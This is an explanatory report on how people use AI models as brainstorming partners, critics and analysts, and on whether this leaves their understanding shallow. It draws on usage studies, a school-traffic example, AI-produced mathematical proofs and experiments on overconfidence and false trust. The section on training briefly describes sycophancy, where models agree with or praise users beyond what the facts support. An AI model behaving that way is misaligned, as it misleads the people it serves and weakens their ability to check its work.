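# Using AI systems as critics and brainstorming partners: what it does to human thinking

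## How people use language models to help them think

A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and answers in ordinary language, usually through a chat window. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are among the most widely used. People use these systems for routine work, such as translating a letter or reformatting a spreadsheet. They also use them for help with thinking, when they might once have asked a colleague or gone to a library.

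Psychologists, economists and education researchers have been measuring how using AI affects human reasoning, and their results can seem to contradict one another. This is partly because "using AI" can mean several quite different ways of working with it, and partly because "helps" can refer to different outcomes, one of which can improve without the others.

### Four uses

Suppose a parent wants her town council to do something about the traffic outside her daughter's school. Cars stop on the crossing at drop-off time, and last month one nearly hit a boy on a scooter. She has an evening to write a letter.

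She might start by brainstorming, asking the model for twenty ways to make the road safer. Its list includes speed humps, a crossing guard, a one-way system, a "walking bus" in which volunteers collect children on foot, and a ban on cars in the street for half an hour at each end of the school day. She keeps two. In brainstorming, the person selects from the model's proposals, so she contributes judgement based on what she knows, such as that the number 14 bus uses the street and that the bus company will fight any humps. But she no longer comes up with the options herself, and she may never think of a remedy that she would have reached after twenty minutes with a blank page.

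For background research, she asks the model who in the council has the power to close a street, and what happened in towns that tried it. The model finds and summarises material, often by searching the web, and she decides what to believe. She can check any claim in the summary, but an omission is much harder to catch because nothing on the screen points to it.

For critique, she writes the letter herself and asks the model for the strongest objections a councillor could raise. The objections might be that she gives no count of the cars, or that she has not considered where they would go instead. She still has to decide which objections are sound and what to do about them, but the ideas being criticized are her own, and she presumably had reasons for them.

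People hand the most thinking over to the model when they ask it for analysis. Suppose she counts 140 cars at the gate in 45 minutes one morning, of which 90 stop to drop off a child and 50 drive straight through. She gives the model these numbers and asks whether closing the street would overload the next one. The model works out that the 50 through-drivers would need another route, adding a little over one car a minute to the neighbouring road, and that the effect of the other 90 depends on how many of those families would walk. She supplies the facts and checks the steps, including the assumptions the model added without her input.

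These uses often overlap in practice. When asked for a critique, the model often also offers a corrected version, and a user who accepts it has moved from proposing ideas to selecting them, perhaps without noticing. A study whose participants "got feedback from AI" may include a good deal of both kinds of use.

### How common the uses are

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, most often for practical guidance, writing and finding information. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after joining, users sent 50% more messages a day than when they joined and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

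The companies do not use brainstorming, research, critique and analysis as categories, so their figures fit these four uses only roughly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages by what the user wants: "asking" means seeking information or clarification, "doing" means wanting the model to produce something or perform a task, and "expressing" means sharing views or feelings without wanting either. Asking is still the largest category outside work, but people are more than twice as likely to send "doing" messages at work as elsewhere. The best published breakdown of total use comes from a slightly older study, from 2025, in which OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard drew on 1.5 million conversations. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the United Nations University's summary of that study, gives 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing.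 Practical guidance, which includes brainstorming, tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29% of use, and information-seeking had grown from 14% to 24%.

Critique is the hardest of the four to identify in these numbers. About two-thirds of the writing requests in the 2025 study asked ChatGPT to change text the user had supplied, and roughly one message in ten fell into a category called "edit or critique provided text". But that category includes both requests to fix commas and requests to find flaws in an argument, which are nearly opposite for the purposes of this report.

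Anthropic classifies whole conversations by what they produce, whereas OpenAI counts messages. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that 17% of Claude conversations mainly produced an explanation, 15% a document or report, and 11% guidance. Analyses and summaries accounted for 6% of conversations about work. Analysis is much more common in some professions. In a study covered by EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), it accounted for 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, although the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

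Anthropic also sorts conversations by style of interaction, and one of its five types, "validation", is fairly close to critique. In the index's January edition, validation, learning and step-by-step iteration on a task together made up just over half of conversations on Claude.ai. In *Learning curves*, the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that validation and learning had both risen slightly by February.

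Many people work with the model rather than just giving it orders, but fewer tell it what kind of partner to be. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with several exchanges each, all from one week in January 2026. Users built on earlier replies in 85.7% of them, but only 30% included instructions on how Claude should interact with the user, such as a request to push back on weak assumptions. In the rest, users got whatever amount of criticism Claude gives by default. Because the sample excluded one-question chats, these figures probably overstate how often the average user does either.

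The best evidence on whether the human or the AI leads comes from outside the AI companies. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from late April and early May 2026. They graded each on a five-level scale from the AI acting alone to complete human control, and 72% were at the fourth level, where the human leads and the AI assists. In 18.2% the AI worked with minimal human input or none. That share was 58.7% for making presentation slides and 4.9% for personal medical guidance. Users also reworked most of what they received. They copied the output unchanged in 21% of conversations on trivial private tasks, compared with 13% on those with the highest stakes, such as contracts and regulatory filings.

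This is only partly reassuring. The Stanford team never saw the conversations. An Anthropic tool had a model label each one and gave the team only the totals. To tune the labelling instructions, the team compared the model's labels with its own on ten public conversations per question, and revised the wording until agreement rose from 56% to 100%. This is a weak check, because the team measured agreement on the same few conversations it used to revise the wording. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its account of the project that some questions that worked on public conversations produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

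At the highest stakes, users adapted the output less often than they did one tier down (52% of conversations against 60%) and more often asked the model to explain it (21%). Shao and colleagues interpret this both as closer scrutiny before relying on the output and as a possible weakening of human oversight where it matters most. Better labelling would not show which interpretation is right. A person who asks for an explanation may be testing the answer or may have no view of her own to compare it with, and the totals would be the same either way.

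### Where a model's suggestions come from

A language model writes by predicting what comes next. In the first stage of training, it processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word or word-fragment that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, one fragment at a time. Because it is trained to predict, it tends to produce typical ideas. Speed humps come up early in the parent's list because they come up early in most writing about school traffic, but the overgrown hedge that hides children from drivers at her corner will not appear unless she mentions it. To turn the model into a useful assistant, developers add a stage of training based on human ratings. Raters choose the better of two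 answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices and score answers accordingly, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. This stage encourages fluent and agreeable answers, because a rater can see in seconds that an answer is well written and courteous but may need an hour to find out whether it is right. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the resulting habit of agreeing with users or praising them more than the facts support.

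These are tendencies, and a user can push against them by asking for odd ideas or harsh objections. Developers also train current models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, where training rewards correctness directly. A program can't check a letter about a school crossing that way, so training for that kind of writing relies more on impressions of quality.

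Anthropic used a classifier to estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each prompt and each reply. Claude's replies averaged about one year above the prompts, a modest sign of the polish. The gap nearly vanished for emails and blog posts, and some of it may only reflect how tersely people type. Still, a user who asks a rough question will often get a reply that sounds better educated than what she wrote.

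### Four outcomes

Whether the model helped the parent depends on which of four results one looks at. The quality of the finished work is how good a councillor would judge the letter to be without knowing who or what wrote it. The quality of her reasoning is whether she weighed the options for good reasons, noticed the weak steps, and ended up about as confident as the evidence allows. Unaided performance is how well she later does a similar task without a model. The diversity of ideas is how much the letters of many parents differ from one another.

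Suppose she asks the model to make her draft more persuasive, and it adds a sentence saying that the closure would cause "traffic evaporation", the planners' term for car trips that people stop making when road space shrinks. The phrase sounds expert, and the council invites her to speak. A councillor asks why the cars would not simply move to the next street. The answer is in her letter, but she cannot give it because she never found out what the phrase meant. The letter is better, but she understands the case no better than before. She may even understand it less well than if she had written the passage herself, since that might have forced her to think about where the cars go. Traffic evaporation is, for her, what can be called an unintegrated idea, one that she can repeat but cannot explain or use.

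The reverse can also happen. She reads the model's objection that she has no figures, goes out to count the cars, and finds that nearly all of them belong to parents at the school. She decides that a walking bus would do more good than a closure and never sends the letter. Her reasoning has clearly improved, although there is no finished work to grade.

Large-scale data from real use suggest that people may scrutinize polished output less carefully. In Anthropic's January sample, when Claude produced a document, code or some other finished object, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal at the start. But they were 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. These differences are small and correlational. Users may doubt work less when it looks finished, but they may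 also have tested the code or shown the draft to a colleague, which the transcripts would not record.

People's impressions of how well they perform without AI are a poor substitute for testing it. Among about 9,700 Claude users whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their usage in spring 2026, 69% reported better work and 68% said they learned more with AI. Those who delegated most were as likely as everyone else to report learning more. Anthropic cautions that these self-assessments do not rule out a loss of skill. Some users are uneasy despite the benefits. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an Israeli lawyer who saves time by having AI review contracts asks, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?"

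A group's ideas can become less diverse even when every individual's work improves. In a made-up example, forty parents write to the council. Working alone, they write letters that a councillor would score at 5 out of 10 on average, and they suggest fifteen different remedies. When they all use the same model, the average rises to 7 but the number of remedies falls to six. Researchers call this pattern homogenisation, and it can arise simply because people choose from similar lists. Each parent has a better letter, but the council has nine fewer remedies to consider and may have lost a useful one, such as cutting back the hedge.

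## What it is to integrate an idea

A person has integrated an idea when they can explain it, apply it to new cases, connect it with their other beliefs and give it up for the right reasons. If they repeat the idea or act on it without being able to do those things, it is unintegrated. The parent's "traffic evaporation" was unintegrated when the councillor questioned her, although it may be partly true of her street. Writers described unintegrated ideas long before chatbots existed, and most of the tests below come from their accounts.

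### Passwords and half-understood beliefs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, described the problem in 2007 with an example from his childhood. At nine he knew from popular physics books that light was waves, and was proud of knowing it. When he was older, he spent three days, on and off, thinking about the wave equation and realised that he'd previously had no idea what a physicist means by "wave".

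In the same essay, *Guessing the Teacher's Password*, a teacher points to a metal plate beside a radiator and asks why its far side feels warmer. A student who has heard a few suitable phrases that term tries "because of heat conduction?" But conduction gives no reason to expect the far side to be warmer, so the answer doesn't explain the difference. The student doesn't notice because he treats the words as a password that earns approval, and draws no expectation from them about what a thermometer would show.

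In *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky (2007) proposes testing whether a person has integrated an idea by asking whether they could regenerate it if they forgot it. He thinks that if he forgot Pythagoras' theorem, he could work it out again if someone handed him a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and told him that the third side was calculable. At nine, he could have recovered "light is waves" only by asking a physicist again. A person who can regenerate an idea can also repair it. Yudkowsky imagines a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold and takes one out for each that returns. An apprentice who has learned only the routine will not know what to do after accidentally dropping in an extra pebble.

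Readers of the essay pointed out that a lot of useful knowledge fails this test. Nobody can work out the Spanish word for "desk" by reasoning or, as a commenter noted in *Seq Rerun Truly Part Of You*, a stranger's given name. Another reader had never memorised the nine times table because he could derive it, and was still a little slower with nines as an adult. So the test suits ideas that offer a reason or a mechanism. It also comes in degrees. Yudkowsky says that the test gets stricter the more one imagines deleting, and hardly anyone could pass a version that required reinventing the notion of mathematical proof.

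The philosopher Alison Hills sets a more attainable standard. In a 2016 paper on understanding why something is so, she argued that a person needs both a correct belief about the reason and control over the link between the reason and the fact. Someone with that control can give the explanation, do the same in similar cases, and work forward from the reason to the fact. They need not have discovered the link themselves, so the account is a better fit for ideas that begin in a chat window. Some philosophers reply that understanding why is just a kind of knowledge and needs no special ability. The dispute matters little here, since one can test for the abilities either way.

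Neither account explains how people come to be so sure of things they barely grasp, but the anthropologist Dan Sperber does. In *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, he gives the example of Bill, who knows little economics and believes that a budget deficit is bad. Bill may hold this belief firmly, but he has only a hazy notion of what it presupposes or implies. In *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, Sperber (1997) distinguishes the beliefs that people form spontaneously from "reflective" ones, which rest on other beliefs. The support for a reflective belief may be an explicit argument or only the belief that the source is reliable. In the second case, the person's confidence depends on the source and is little evidence of how well they understand the content. A user who trusts a language model can therefore be quite certain of a sentence she only vaguely understands.

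### Five tests on the school street

Put together, these accounts suggest five questions to ask about the parent and her phrase.

- Can she restate the idea without using the phrase?
- Could she rebuild it if she forgot it, perhaps with a hint?
- Can she apply it to a case the model never mentioned?
- Can she say what would show it to be wrong?
- Does she notice when it conflicts with something else she believes?

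According to the model's sentence, closing the street would make the traffic "evaporate" rather than move to other roads. She can quickly check how much she has learned from this with a test from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, whom Yudkowsky cites. McDermott advised AI programmers to replace the suggestive English names in their programs with arbitrary codes and see whether they still admired the result. The sentence would then read that closing the street will make the traffic G1073. If she can add nothing to that, she has learned only the word. "Evaporate" is also slightly misleading here, because traffic falls only when particular people change what they do, whereas a puddle dries up by itself.

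That is the start of a proper restatement. When driving becomes slower or more awkward, some people walk, travel at another time, combine two errands or stay at home. She could then work out the rest by asking what each driver would do on a morning when the street is closed. Of the 140 cars she counted in 45 minutes, 50 drove straight through and 90 were families dropping off children. The 50 are presumably on their way to work, and a detour adds a minute or two, so nearly all of them will take the next road. Suppose 30 of the 90 families live close enough to walk and decide to do so. The other 60 will still drive and will stop at the nearest open corner.

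On these figures, about a fifth of the trips (30 of 140) disappear, and the other 110 cars move to other roads. If they all use the next road, it gains about two and a half cars a minute, and more than half of those will be pulling over to let children out. The phrase describes something real, but she could have worked out from numbers she already had that the sentence in her letter is mostly false for her street, and that the closure might move the danger to the next road.

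By the same reasoning, the idea would do badly on a street full of commuters with an easy parallel route, or at a school where few families live within walking distance. It should do better where a council closes a bridge and the next crossing is miles away. It also suggests the reverse, that widening a road will attract trips people were not making before. To test the idea, she could ask the council to count cars on the street and its neighbours for a week before a trial closure and a week during it. It would be refuted if the neighbouring roads gained about as many cars as the closed street lost.

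Noticing conflicts is harder to test, because nobody prompts it. Perhaps a gas company dug up a nearby road for three weeks last spring, and she complained to her neighbours the whole time that all its traffic was coming down her street. She remembers this but hasn't realised that it bears on her letter. The two may be compatible, since drivers have less reason to change their habits for three weeks than for a permanent closure. But she would have to notice the tension before she could resolve it, and a councillor who lived through the same roadworks may notice it before she does.

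Restating an idea is the weakest of these tests, since a person can reword a sentence without understanding it, or ask the model to reword it for her. Applying the idea to a new case is much harder to fake. People can pass some of the tests and fail others, so it is usually better to say how far someone has integrated an idea than to say only whether they have.

### False, borrowed and trusted ideas

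A person can thoroughly integrate a false idea. A traffic engineer might believe that every displaced car turns up on the next road, cite twenty years of cases, and name the traffic count that would change her mind. She is wrong, but evidence could correct her. The parent's idea has far fewer connections that evidence could test. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that someone who believes beavers live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers, true or false.

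It also doesn't matter much where an idea came from. Almost everything anyone knows began with somebody else, and Yudkowsky advises making sure that a thought that came from outside comes from inside as well. If the parent asks the model what evaporation means, applies the idea to her own figures and finds where it fails, the idea is hers in every sense that the tests measure.

Trust in an expert is a harder case for the definition. A patient who finishes a course of antibiotics because her doctor told her to may fail all five tests and still be acting sensibly. Her belief is unintegrated by the definition used here, but that need not be a criticism, because someone can have good grounds for a belief without being able to do much with it. A later section discusses when deference is rational, but the patient already differs from the parent in an important way. She knows that she is relying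 on her doctor, and if a friend asked whether the same pills would help his cough, she would probably tell him to see a doctor himself. The parent presents the phrase as her own reason and applies it to a street that no planner has looked at. If the council's engineer did expect a fifth of the traffic to disappear, the parent could have written that and referred the councillor's question to the engineer.

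### Do unintegrated ideas damage reasoning?

The case for thinking so can be set out in four steps.

1. An unintegrated idea has few links to the person's other beliefs.
2. People catch errors and misapplications largely through such links, as when a claim clashes with a memory or with a number they know.
3. People nevertheless act on unintegrated ideas and draw further conclusions from them.
4. So mistakes in these ideas tend to go unseen, and they spread.

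Yudkowsky illustrates the lack of links with Wittgenstein's image of a wheel that is not part of the mechanism because nothing else moves when it turns. But nobody's beliefs form a single mechanism. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* recounts Bendaña and Mandelbaum's 2021 argument that people store beliefs in separate fragments tied to particular contexts, which lets them hold inconsistent beliefs. On this view, the engineer may also forget at home what she knows at the office. If they are right, integrated and unintegrated ideas differ only in degree, and integration offers less protection than one might hope. Still, the engineer has far more places where a mistake about traffic could show up. The same theory also holds that people automatically accept what they take in and reject it only with effort, so merely reading the model's sentence might leave the parent half believing it.

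A person may also fill in a missing link later. Children learn that photosynthesis is how plants turn light into food years before they hear of the pores in a leaf, and they can connect the later facts to the definition. Yudkowsky grants that "heat conduction" could be a first step if the student goes on to ask what the phrase means and what it leads him to expect. The parent who puts "traffic evaporation" into a finished letter has no particular reason to ask such questions.

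The strongest objection to the claim about catching errors is that intellectual labour can be divided, so other people can have the links that one person lacks. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but airliners fly because each part has someone who does. The mathematician Terence Tao sees a chance of something similar in his own field, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*. He says mathematicians have never been able to specialise as industry does, and that AI combined with formal checking could fill the gaps in a collaborator's skills. But he adds that how much automation is useful depends on how strict the verification is.

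That condition seems right for the council letter too, since dividing the labour works when people know which part is theirs. Arguably the system worked, because the parent made a claim and the councillor asked about its weak point. But the councillor might not have asked. Readers often treat a confident technical term as a sign that the writer has looked into the matter. If the writer assumes that the model did so, both are relying on a check that nobody made.

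A more radical objection is that the links need not be in the person's head. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that things outside the skull can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Klowden and Tao make a related but milder claim in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), that AI is the latest in a long line of human tools for creating and organising ideas. If the parent always has a model with her, perhaps we should test the parent and the model together. Together they would pass most of the tests. For example, if asked when traffic fails to evaporate,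 a current model will give a good answer in seconds.

Clark and Chalmers' own conditions cause some difficulty for this objection. Otto's notebook is always with him, he can consult it easily, and he trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this condition was necessary. The parent has never seen, let alone accepted, most of what the model would tell her. The larger difficulty is that notebooks and chatbots both have to be consulted. The model can explain the exceptions if she asks about them, but it has no information about last spring's roadworks, and she has no reason to mention them. This reply will weaken as systems improve. A model with access to her messages to the neighbours could point out the conflict unasked. The objection is therefore stronger against tests of explanation, since a tool can already do most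 of the explaining, than against the test of noticing, since for most users no tool yet does the noticing.

There is also reason to doubt that people act on ideas they have not integrated. The psychologist Hugo Mercier holds that people believe most false rumours only reflectively, in Sperber's sense. *Reflective vs intuitive belief*, a page of notes on the distinction, quotes him as saying that the rumours "would have much more serious consequences" if people believed them intuitively. On this view, people repeat an unintegrated idea, perhaps to show whose side they are on, but it mostly does not change what they do. Bill, for example, can deplore the deficit for years without changing how he runs his household.

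This is probably true of many impressive phrases that people pick up from a model, and it should make us less alarmed about them. It applies less when the user's job is to produce words that other people act on. The parent's sentence about "traffic evaporation" may persuade a council to close a street even if the idea never changes her own behaviour. The same holds for a manager's strategy paper or a doctor's referral letter.

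Even if every step holds, it follows only that an unintegrated idea carries a risk, and some risks are worth taking. Someone who supports a lower speed limit outside the school but can't explain how stopping distances grow with speed is better placed than someone with no view. Memorised conclusions are also quick to use, as the reader with the slow nines found. The argument is strongest when a person applies an idea to a situation its source never considered and no one else is likely to check. The parent met the first of these conditions and nearly met the second.

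### Two cases from mathematics

Research mathematics is a hard test of all this, because since 2026 AI systems have been producing ideas there that their users could not have had. In one case, the users seem to have integrated the idea afterwards.

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest cable layout that joins a group of towns. Computer scientists had long wanted an algorithm that finds it in linear time, meaning its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Karger, Klein and Tarjan found one in 1995 that relied on random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle found one without randomness whose running time exceeds linear only by a factor that grows so slowly that it hardly matters in practice. Slides for the University of Illinois' *Algorithms & Models of Computation* (2020) still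 listed as open whether a linear-time algorithm without randomness exists.

On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), which settles the problem. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose wife had spent roughly two years on the problem, quotes their account. The main ideas came entirely from an AI, OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three carefully verified the argument, then worked to simplify and clarify it.

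They probably do well on the tests above, though they would fail if integrating an idea meant having thought of it first. To verify a proof by hand, a person has to see why each step follows. Simplifying it demands more, because a person who removes a step must know what it was for. This is close to what Hills means by control over the link between a result and its reason. We can't tell from what they wrote about their work whether they could adapt the method to a neighbouring problem, or whether all three understand it equally well. But even if they borrowed the idea, they appear to have integrated it, which the parent never did with "traffic evaporation".

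The other case is a proof that a computer has checked and that almost nobody understands. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program verify every step. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 new results, some with Lean certificates. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards such a proof for many years, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked Astra what one key component achieved, the model assembled the answer from claims scattered across the paper.

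Her reaction also shows how integrated background knowledge helps. Though she did not yet understand the proof, she could tell which of its citations were irrelevant, which earlier impossibility results it should have discussed, and which more natural construction might also work. She was using the model to help her understand the proof, and she asked it questions that few other people could have asked.

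In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. That leaves much less to read, but the shortening isn't evidence of human understanding here, because Claude did it. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expected mathematicians to be satisfied only once they could explain, distil and reconstruct the ideas for themselves. These are very nearly the tests listed earlier.

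These proofs show that the definition needs refining, because someone can integrate a claim without integrating the reason for it. Mathematicians integrated the Riemann hypothesis without a proof. They know what it says about the primes, what follows from it, and what would refute it, but not why it is true. The parent doesn't know why traffic evaporates either, and she is also unclear about what it would mean if it did.

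The proofs also weaken part of the argument about harm. Lean finds the errors that people would otherwise catch through their other beliefs, and finds them more reliably, so a verified proof can be sound even if no one understands it. If there is a loss, it must come from something other than unnoticed mistakes.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) says that people could hardly solve problems without also producing the other things mathematicians want, such as new techniques, trained students and a shared body of theory. An AI can produce a solution without the rest. Tao therefore describes a longer process, in which mathematicians generate a proof, verify it, explain it, digest it into their own work and finally build it into the standard theory of the subject. He expects results to pile up between these stages, and some already have. A website that collects problems posed by Paul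 Erdős has received dozens of AI-generated proofs, and in several cases the submitters declared that they were not qualified to vouch for them.

Tao also warns, in a point that applies well beyond mathematics, that a model's polished proof can make the routine and difficult steps look equally easy, leaving a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". When people write up a proof, the hard parts usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao fought his way through Jean Bourgain's papers, annotating them in frustration, and came to understand how Bourgain thought. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports the mathematician Martin Hairer's remedy, which is to attack the AI's output, trace its sources, and rewrite it in one's own words.

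Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. The spanning-tree paper would probably meet this standard, but nobody could give such a talk from 17.4 million lines of Lean. The rule would keep true theorems out of the journals for as long as people need to digest them, which Aaronson thinks will probably take years for the Riemann hypothesis. A researcher who only wants to use the theorem gains nothing from the delay. The rule is easiest to defend where human understanding is part of the purpose of the work, as Tao believes it is in mathematics. It also makes sense for a council letter, because no program can check the parent's claim about her street, and having to explain it to someone who asks questions is one of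 the few checks it will get.

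## Feeling that one understands

The parent presumably felt that she understood the model's sentence about traffic evaporation, since otherwise she would have asked what the phrase meant or left it out of her letter. People use this feeling to decide when to stop asking questions, so it matters how closely the feeling matches what they could explain. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate their own understanding, then compare this perceived understanding with their test results.

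### Why an idea can impress someone who has not grasped it

Part of the feeling comes from fluency, the ease of reading and taking in a text. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against the background. People judged the legible statements true slightly more often, though the colour had no bearing on whether they were true. Ease is a reasonable cue in ordinary life. Familiar claims are easy to read and are probably true more often than not, and clear writing on a difficult subject has usually come from someone who knew the subject. Language models weaken the connection between clear writing and knowledge, because a model can write a smooth paragraph about something it has no information on.

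People also overrate their understanding of things that nobody has explained to them. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They taught Yale graduate students to use a seven-point scale to rate their understanding of dozens of devices and phenomena, such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. For a few of these, each student wrote a step-by-step explanation of how it works and then rated their understanding again. The students then answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock, and gave another rating. Finally, they read a short expert explanation and rated both what they had known before and what they knew now.

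The students' ratings fell once they tried to explain, and rose again only after they read the expert's account. In further experiments, the fall was much smaller or absent for capital cities, recipes and film plots. People notice at once when they cannot name a capital, but those who know a few parts of a mechanism can easily suppose that they could supply the rest. Devices with many visible parts produced the most overconfidence, perhaps because people mistake what they could work out by looking at the object for what they already know. A user has a model's answer in front of them in much the same way. The final rise may matter most for chatbots, which offer that kind of expert account. Rozenblit and Keil did not test whether the students could explain the lock after reading about it.

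Other people's knowledge can also make people feel that they understand something. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Messeri and Crockett describe an experiment in which people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, though they had learned nothing about how it worked. In other studies, people who searched the internet for explanations mistook what they could look up for what they knew.

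Obscure writing can impress people too. In a 2010 essay, Dan Sperber, the anthropologist who described Bill and the budget deficit, called this the guru effect. A reader who trusts a famous philosopher expects each sentence to be worth the effort of understanding it. When she can't make sense of one, that trust makes her more likely to conclude that the thought is too deep for her than that the philosopher wrote nonsense. She then thinks more highly of the philosopher, so the next obscure passage impresses her more.

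Clarity and obscurity can both impress readers, and a single sentence can have both. The sentence about traffic evaporation is easy to read, so nothing in it makes the parent stop, and its technical term suggests expertise. Even so, the guru effect is probably weaker with a chatbot than with a philosopher. A follower may be unable or ashamed to ask what the philosopher meant, while a chatbot user can get a plainer version in seconds if she thinks to ask.

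People can find a sentence profound even when there is nothing in it to understand. In 2015 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked nearly 300 undergraduates to rate ten sentences that websites had assembled at random from impressive words, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". On a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), the average rating was 2.6, and about a quarter of the students averaged more than 3. Students who did worse on tests of reasoning and vocabulary tended to give higher ratings. The question somewhat encourages this result, since it asks how profound a sentence is and not whether it means anything. Calling a sentence profound is also very different from acting on it. Still, if random words can seem deep, a feeling of depth is poor evidence that one has understood something.

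### Confidence after using a chatbot

None of those experiments involved a language model. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared perceived and measured understanding among 85 students and recent graduates who used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model. Each person spent six to eight minutes learning an academic concept with the model's help, and ten to fifteen minutes on a coin-weighing puzzle. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded against a fixed scheme. One group had a standard chatbot. The other groups had versions that asked them to explain the answer in their own words, confronted them with counterarguments, or gave hints before solutions.

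On the concept, users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 and scored 1.90 out of 3. Those who had to explain the answer back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. On the puzzle, users of the standard chatbot again scored lowest, at 1.40 out of 4, and the group that received hints scored about 45% higher.

One would expect this from the illusion of explanatory depth, and a participant in the explain-back group gave much the same reason: "if I have to explain it, I first must understand." But the statistics are weaker than the pattern suggests. The groups' scores differed significantly overall only on the puzzle, and the difference in self-ratings on the concept was a third of a point. The standard chatbot also gave longer answers, and only the other groups could generate quizzes and summaries, which makes it hard to tell which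 feature made the difference. Everyone used AI, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot leaves people more overconfident than a textbook chapter would.

### When explanations mislead and when they help

Models usually give reasons for their answers, and the reasons can make a wrong answer feel right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems that most users could not check. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model from 2025. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

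Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw R1's full working, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. For each problem, these four groups said whether the extra text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Said it helped | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
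|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full working | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the working | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Participants most often said that the one-sided argument had helped them see how the AI, R1, reached its answer. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written that argument afterwards, so it contained no information about what R1 had done. R1's own working, the only text produced while reaching the answer, got the lowest rating.

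People shown the one-sided argument also accepted the most wrong answers, but this finding is less solid. Each group judged about a hundred wrong answers, so the difference between 58.0% and 54.2% is about four judgements. The argument also helped people recognise right answers. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and by that measure the one-sided argument (43.9%) did slightly better than no explanation (47.3%). Presenting arguments both for and against did best, at 40.9%.

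Better evidence that the feeling misleads comes from the group that saw R1's full working. When people found the working helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged only 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. With the one-sided arguments, however, people judged somewhat better when they found them helpful (59.6% correct, against 50.0% when they didn't). So feeling helped sometimes went with worse judgment and sometimes with better, and the participants had no way of knowing which.

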